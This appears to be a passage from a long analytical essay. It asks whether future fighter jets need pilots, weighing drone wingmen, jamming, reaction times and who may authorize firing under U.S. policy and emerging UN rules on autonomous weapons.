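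That may change because the Marines and the Dutch have chosen the F-35 as their only fighter, and Australia has more F-35s than Super Hornets. For them, using the F-35 to command drones is the obvious way to get a fighter-led team, whereas the U.S. Air Force has several other fighter types to choose from.

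## Why keep a pilot in the cockpit at all?

The best reason to keep a pilot in the cockpit is that she can still decide to fire when the enemy has jammed every radio. A drone that loses contact has to go home, follow its last order or choose targets for itself, and the U.S. Air Force has promised that its CCAs will not fire without human authorization. This reason applies only to some missions, and it would no longer hold if governments let drones choose targets and the software proved good enough. Several other arguments for keeping the pilot, and some for removing her, are weaker than they sound.

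### The case for a pilotless fighter

People have been predicting the end of the fighter pilot for almost seventy years. In 1957 the British government cancelled most of its new fighter projects because it expected missiles to take over their work. Stuff (2025) dates the first premature predictions to that year and notes that US Navy leaders made a similar forecast in 2015. In November 2026 the head of the Royal Air Force raised the possibility again, saying that advances in autonomous aircraft could change military aviation, though Britain still intends to build one more crewed fighter first (Ryan, 2026).

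Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, has made the best-known prediction that drones will replace crewed fighters. In February 2020 he told an Air Force audience in Florida that the era of the fighter jet had passed. He also suggested on Twitter that the F-35's competitor should be a drone that a person steers by remote control, with software helping to manoeuvre it. In November 2024 he wrote that drones had made crewed fighters obsolete and that flying them would only get pilots killed.

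Lockheed Martin replied in *Future Fighters* that jets like the F-35 remain essential because they share information and connect other forces. But an uncrewed aircraft could also carry the sensors and radios needed to do this. Justin Bronk, an air power analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, told the Financial Times that all three next-generation fighter programmes were still debating, to some extent, whether the central aircraft would have a pilot (RUSI, *Musk’s attack on F-35s fuels debate over expensive fighter jets*, 2024). Three months later the United States ordered the F-47, a crewed fighter.

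In *Nightfall*, Captain Michael Byrnes of the U.S. Air Force (2014) imagined a small, very stealthy drone called FQ-X that would fly into gun range of an enemy fighter and out-turn it. Its cameras would pick out a vulnerable part, such as the front of the engine, and its computer would put one explosive shell there. The FQ-X would share what it had learned with other drones, and if the enemy shot it down, a ground station would keep the record of its last moments. By Byrnes's figures, two cannon shells cost about $20 and a short-range missile about $300,000. He thought a single FQ-X with a few hundred shells could destroy an entire fleet.

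Byrnes also objected to using drones as wingmen. He thought supporters of the idea assumed that drones could only strengthen crewed fighters and would never beat them. If he was right, an F-35 leading two drones would be vulnerable to an enemy's uncrewed fighters.

"Dark Horizon", Byrnes's 2015 sequel in Air & Space Power Journal, blamed the Air Force's attachment to cockpits for slowing the change. Byrnes surveyed 114 drone pilots and sensor operators and found that overwork, a culture biased towards traditional flying and the service's reluctance to improve their conditions were driving people out. He asked whether the Air Force would give up one production lot of F-35s over ten years to renew its drone force. Pilots' pride may well delay good ideas, but a survey of drone crews could not show whether a pilotless fighter was a good idea.

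Another argument is that missiles could replace the fighter as well as its pilot. The Stimson Center's *America's New Stealth Jets Don't Need Pilots* contends that cruise, ballistic and hypersonic missiles can already do most of what new crewed aircraft would do over enemy territory. This substitution works best against fixed targets. A missile can be used only once, and it cannot patrol beside a tanker for an hour.

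### Turning, endurance and reaction time

A human body limits how hard a fighter can turn. According to Stuff, some estimates put the loss of performance at up to 80 per cent, though it adds that people may dispute the figure. A trained pilot in a pressure suit can stand about nine times the force of gravity for a short time. An aircraft flying level at speed *v* and pulling *n* times gravity turns in a circle of radius

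*v*² / (*g*√(*n*² − 1))

At 300 metres per second, an aircraft's turn radius is about 1,030 metres at nine times gravity and about 610 metres at fifteen. The tighter turn is a large advantage in a gunfight. But the drag that comes from producing lift grows with the square of the load factor *n*, so it would be about 2.8 times as great in the tighter turn, and the drone would quickly lose speed. Modern short-range missiles can also turn several times harder than either aircraft. The stronger airframe would cost more, and an attritable drone is meant to be cheap enough to lose.

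Leaving out the cockpit saves the weight of the seat, canopy and oxygen supply, which helps explain why a CCA can be much smaller than an F-35. A smaller aircraft has less room for fuel, weapons and a large radar, so some of the weight saving comes from reduced capability.

The first CCAs make little use of a machine's ability to fly without tiring. They cannot refuel in the air, so they will run out of fuel long before a pilot would be too tired to continue. A flight of 1,400 kilometres each way takes a little over three hours at 850 kilometres an hour, and pilots often fly for longer than that. A later drone that could refuel in flight might stay on patrol for a day.

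Byrnes puts a person's reaction to a simple signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds, and a computer can make many corrections in that time. The delay matters at close range, where an aircraft crossing at 150 metres per second moves about 38 metres in a quarter of a second, more than twice the length of an F-35. It matters less in the invented intercept, where the two sides closed at 550 metres per second and covered less than 140 metres out of 40 kilometres in the same time. Identifying the target also takes far longer than pressing the button. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review defends the crewed fighter on the grounds that split-second human reactions decide fights for control of the air. Software reacts faster than people, so that argument favours the drone.

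The remaining advantage of drones is that there is no pilot to lose, but money is a small part of it. Byrnes estimated the cost of a fighter pilot at $2.6 million, less than 2 per cent of the $148 million he gave for an F-22. The greater loss is a life and years of experience. An air force can copy software to every drone in an afternoon, but this copies any faults too. An enemy who finds a weakness could use it against all the drones until engineers notice and correct it, although Byrnes expected that the same tactic might never work twice against his drones.

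### Byrnes's second thoughts

Eleven years after *Nightfall*, Michael W. Byrnes, by then a lieutenant colonel, was one of four Air Force officers who criticized the service's plans for autonomous fighters. In *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), Browne, Harp and colleagues argue that the software cannot yet make sense of what its sensors detect, that nobody can collect enough realistic training data in peacetime, and that enemies can fool the software with simple tricks.

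The officers point out that a pilot's displays sometimes show friends as enemies, show aircraft that do not exist and miss real ones. An experienced pilot can realise that she does not understand the situation and look for more information. The famous demonstrations left this problem out. When Kendall flew in the X-62A in 2024, the opposing fighter sent the software a continuous feed of its own position, which no enemy would do. The software also flew only parts of the flight. The Air Force had announced that nobody touched the controls at any point, and it corrected the announcement after the officers complained.

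Browne and colleagues note that there is little real combat data to learn from, since American pilots had last shot down crewed fighters in 1999 and 2017. They cite a program that detected breast cancer with 93 per cent accuracy at one hospital but 70 per cent at another, where the lighting, patients and procedures differed. They also describe researchers who deceived a recognition program by putting small stickers on a stop sign, causing it to classify the sign as a speed limit with more than 90 per cent confidence.

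Some of the article is out of date. It treats self-driving cars as a failure, although Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. It also says that the X-62A could not take off, land or set up a fight without help, and CCAs now manage more of a flight than that. The Turkish Kızılelma has found a jet target with its own radar and hit it. But that target used no deception, and the central objection, that no test has required software to identify the aircraft around it in a confused air battle, still holds.

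The four officers do not like loyal wingmen much better. In early 2023 senior leaders wanted drones that could fight "untethered" when the enemy jammed communications. By late 2024 Kendall was saying that a CCA that lost its link would return to base by default, which he admitted "takes them out of the fight". Browne and colleagues conclude that the drones would then be least useful in the conditions that were supposed to justify them. An enemy would also have good reason to concentrate its attacks on the jet giving the orders. Shooting down an F-35 commanding two drones could put three aircraft out of action, or nine if it commanded eight, unless another leader took over the drones.

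The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) is more favourable to this arrangement and forecasts that drones will not replace fighter pilots "any time soon". Its examples of drone roles come from the Air Force's own programme, so they are more useful for describing the current plan than for testing it.

### When the links are jammed

Bronk's argument for crewed aircraft draws on the war in Ukraine. In *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (RUSI, 2025), he writes that Russia has the world's most formidable defences against drones, including jammers at every level of its ground forces. Only a small fraction of the drones Ukraine launches reach their targets. Russian troops also locate drone operators by their signals and attack them with artillery, glide bombs and other drones.

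Bronk is writing about small battlefield drones and cheap one-way attack drones. Many of them depend on continuous video and steering signals, whereas a loyal wingman needs only an occasional short order. He supports using drones as jammers and decoys to open the way for aircraft and artillery, and mentions the RAF's plans for such drones with approval. His evidence is a reason not to rely on links and to remember that operators can become targets, but it does not show how a CCA would fare.

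He also argues that once an air force controls the sky, a jet can drop guided bombs costing $20,000 to $30,000 each and destroy far more than the same money spent on drones would. That favours reusable aircraft over drones that fly into their targets, but a reusable jet without a pilot could drop the same bombs.

Musk's remotely controlled fighter is the version most exposed to jamming, because a person has to keep steering it. It also suffers from delay, since a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres high, and back down. The operator sees an event a quarter of a second late, and the response takes another quarter of a second to arrive. That delay alone is longer than the human reaction time that Byrnes wanted to eliminate. Low-orbit satellites cut the delay greatly, but the aircraft still needs the link.

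A remote operator can therefore replace the pilot on missions where the link is likely to hold, or where planners can choose the targets before take-off. Better autonomy would help the drone keep flying, searching and avoiding missiles without a link, but the drone would still not have permission to attack new targets.

A pilot in the cockpit carries the authority to fire with her, but rules can limit it. In the Gulf War, only F-15C pilots were allowed to fire at long range without outside help identifying the target. An F-35 has better sensors, but under a similar rule, jamming might still prevent its pilot from firing beyond visual range, in which case she could fly closer to look.

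### A person on the spot

Sometimes a fighter pilot's whole task is to look at another aircraft. In August 2005 the crew of a Cypriot airliner stopped answering the radio, and the aircraft flew on towards Athens. Two Greek F-16 pilots flew alongside and saw the captain's seat empty and the co-pilot slumped over the controls. The cabin had lost pressure, and the aircraft later ran out of fuel and crashed. A controller could not have told from radar whether the crew was incapacitated or the aircraft had been hijacked. A drone's cameras might now send back the same view, if the link worked and someone was free to watch.

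At long range the pilot has no such advantage. Sixty kilometres from the enemy, she sees symbols on a screen that a controller on the ground could also see.

A pilot close enough to see a target can still misjudge it. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq flew past two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters to identify them, mistook them for Russian-made Hinds and shot them down, killing 26 people. The crew of a radar aircraft controlling the area did not prevent the attack. A tired controller on the ground might have made the same mistake.

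*Clarity and Consequence*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, argues that drones can improve the pilot's judgement. If drones fly ahead and draw fire, she does not have to dodge missiles and has time to compare her sensors, check for civilians and, if necessary, call off the attack. That is plausible as long as directing the drones does not use up the time they save. In the German simulator trials, most pilots could not say afterwards how many air-defence sites their drones had dealt with.

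Many people also hold that a human must bear responsibility for killing. This is a good reason to have a person decide, but that person need not be in the cockpit. Reaper crews thousands of kilometres away answer for their strikes under the same laws as fighter pilots. Byrnes thought responsibility was clear when a drone worked as intended, since it ran from the operator up the chain of command, but unclear when the drone did something nobody had ordered. He used the Black Hawk case as a warning here too, because people made all the decisions, many of them made mistakes, and nobody went to prison.

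### Who may decide to fire

In 2016, Work promised not to hand machines the decision to kill. AFP's *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) reports that he also warned that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how best to compete. Ash Carter, the defence secretary he served under, was firmer, promising that there would "always" be a human in charge of decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*.

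The Pentagon's written rule, Directive 3000.09, is looser than either promise. It requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows autonomous weapons, though most need extra approval from senior officials. The 2023 revision kept the phrase about judgment unchanged from the 2012 original, according to an annotated copy by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023). The Pentagon also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software.

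Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the earlier text. According to Just Security, the American government defended the vagueness at a UN meeting in 2016, saying that the right level of judgement depends on the situation. This argument has some merit, since a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles needs different supervision from a drone hunting aircraft. But the vagueness makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to tell when a particular drone would break the rule.

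The directive's requirements don't apply to unarmed platforms, so a scout that carries only sensors may search and track by itself. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the directive also exempts some weapons from the extra senior review, including autonomous ones that defend deployed drones by attacking "materiel targets" while an operator supervises. The Air Force could therefore let a CCA shoot at an incoming missile, with the pilot able to intervene, more easily than it could let the drone hunt for targets. It is much less clear whether a crewed fighter would count as a materiel target.

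The rules may have loosened since. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Just Security, the order gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the new version was due around September. Just Security also notes that no report has shown the United States fielding an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets, though the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so.

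### What an approval is worth

In the CCA firing tests, the human decision to fire was easy because the targets existed only in software and everyone had agreed on them in advance. In Australia's test, the radar aircraft's crew authorised the Ghost Bat's shot, but they were also expecting the target. These tests confirmed that the drones wait for an order and carry it out correctly, but could not show whether the person giving the order would have noticed a mistake.

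In the invented intercept, the shooter requested permission to fire 40 kilometres from the enemy, and after 27 seconds it would be dangerously close. If the pilot has ten seconds to spare, she can check that these are the jets she chose, that they are still coming and that nobody has reported a friendly aircraft there, but she has no time to go through the sensor readings behind each track. If the software fused two aircraft into one track or gave a track the wrong identity, her screen will show the same error.

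The useful part of the pilot's judgement therefore comes earlier, when she decides which aircraft are hostile. Her approval ten seconds before launch confirms that nothing has changed. This can work well, and fighter pilots already do something similar when they fire a missile that guides itself for the last few kilometres. But the approval becomes meaningless if she never has a reason to refuse, or if refusing takes longer than agreeing.

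Testers could measure how well a pilot catches the software's mistakes by having it request 100 shots in a simulator, two of them at friendly aircraft. They would count how many of those two the pilot stops and how many of the 98 correct requests she wrongly refuses. A pilot who approves all 100 does not prevent any mistaken shots. The Air Force has not published any such figures for the CCA.

Approving an attack earlier gives the pilot more time, but the order is then more likely to be out of date when the drones arrive. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a specific tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide, and it is unclear whether the original order allows the swarm to hunt them one by one. Tanks moving at 36 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 450 square kilometres, which could also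 contain other vehicles. Jets could scatter over a far larger area in two minutes.

Byrnes proposed dividing an air battle into searching, stalking, closing in, capture and kill, and giving the drone a different level of independence in each. The drone would stay silent for most of the fight and call its operator only when the moral question came up. This limits radio use, but the one essential message would come when the drone is closest to the enemy's jammers.

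He also suggested letting drones fire freely at uncrewed aircraft while requiring consent to kill a person. This compromise may become attractive as more air forces buy drones, but it needs software that can tell whether an aircraft has a pilot, and radar does not show that. An F-16 that the Air Force has converted into a target drone looks like any other F-16. An enemy could also make the drones hesitate by putting pilots in a few aircraft of a type that usually has none.

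### The rules that governments are starting to write

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013 and formed a formal group of experts in 2016. Just Security blames disagreement over definitions for much of the slow progress. In November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a slower process ending in a voluntary agreement, and Russia opposes binding rules.

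The wording of the text matters more for a future pilotless fighter than for today's loyal wingman. If it restricts weapons that choose their own targets, it probably wouldn't cover a drone attacking two jets that a pilot picked. If it requires that a person be able to stop an attack at any time, a drone could not finish an attack after losing its link. Air forces that rejected such a rule could keep their drones fighting under jamming while others had to send theirs home, which is the competition Work was worried about.

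### Does losing a drone matter less?

Leaders have usually reacted more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to attack Iranian targets but called off the strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander later said that his forces had chosen not to fire at a nearby American patrol aircraft with about 35 people on board. If that is true, both sides treated killing a crew as more serious than destroying a drone.

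In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck a Reaper over the Black Sea, and its American operators had to crash it into the water. The United States protested, published the video and kept flying in the region. In September 2025 two Dutch F-35s shot down several Russian drones that had entered Polish airspace, and Russia did not attack anyone in return. The flights continued, however, and RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, from September 2026, describes a steady increase in drones entering NATO airspace over the previous 18 months, including some stray Ukrainian ones.

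Losing a crew does not always lead to fighting. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a surveillance aircraft in 1969, and President Nixon decided against retaliating. Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in 2015 and its pilot died, but Russia responded mainly with economic sanctions. Drone incidents can also lead to fighting. In February 2018 an Iranian drone flew into Israel from Syria and started an exchange of strikes. Israel shot down the drone and bombed the vehicle controlling it. Syrian missiles then brought down one of the Israeli F-16s, whose crew ejected, and Israel made its largest response, attacking about a dozen more targets in Syria.

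These cases suggest that an empty cockpit makes it easier for a government to do nothing. It may also make governments more willing to send drones into disputed airspace, and their opponents more willing to shoot at the drones. Byrnes cited a related worry from Armin Krishnan, who wrote *Killer Robots*, that politicians would be drawn to wars without casualties on their own side and neglect the long-term consequences.

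Most of the drones in these incidents flew without crewed fighters beside them, and the larger American ones were easy to recognise. A CCA would fly near crewed fighters, carry missiles and be hard to tell from them on radar. An enemy commander who wanted to send a warning by shooting down a drone might kill a pilot by mistake.
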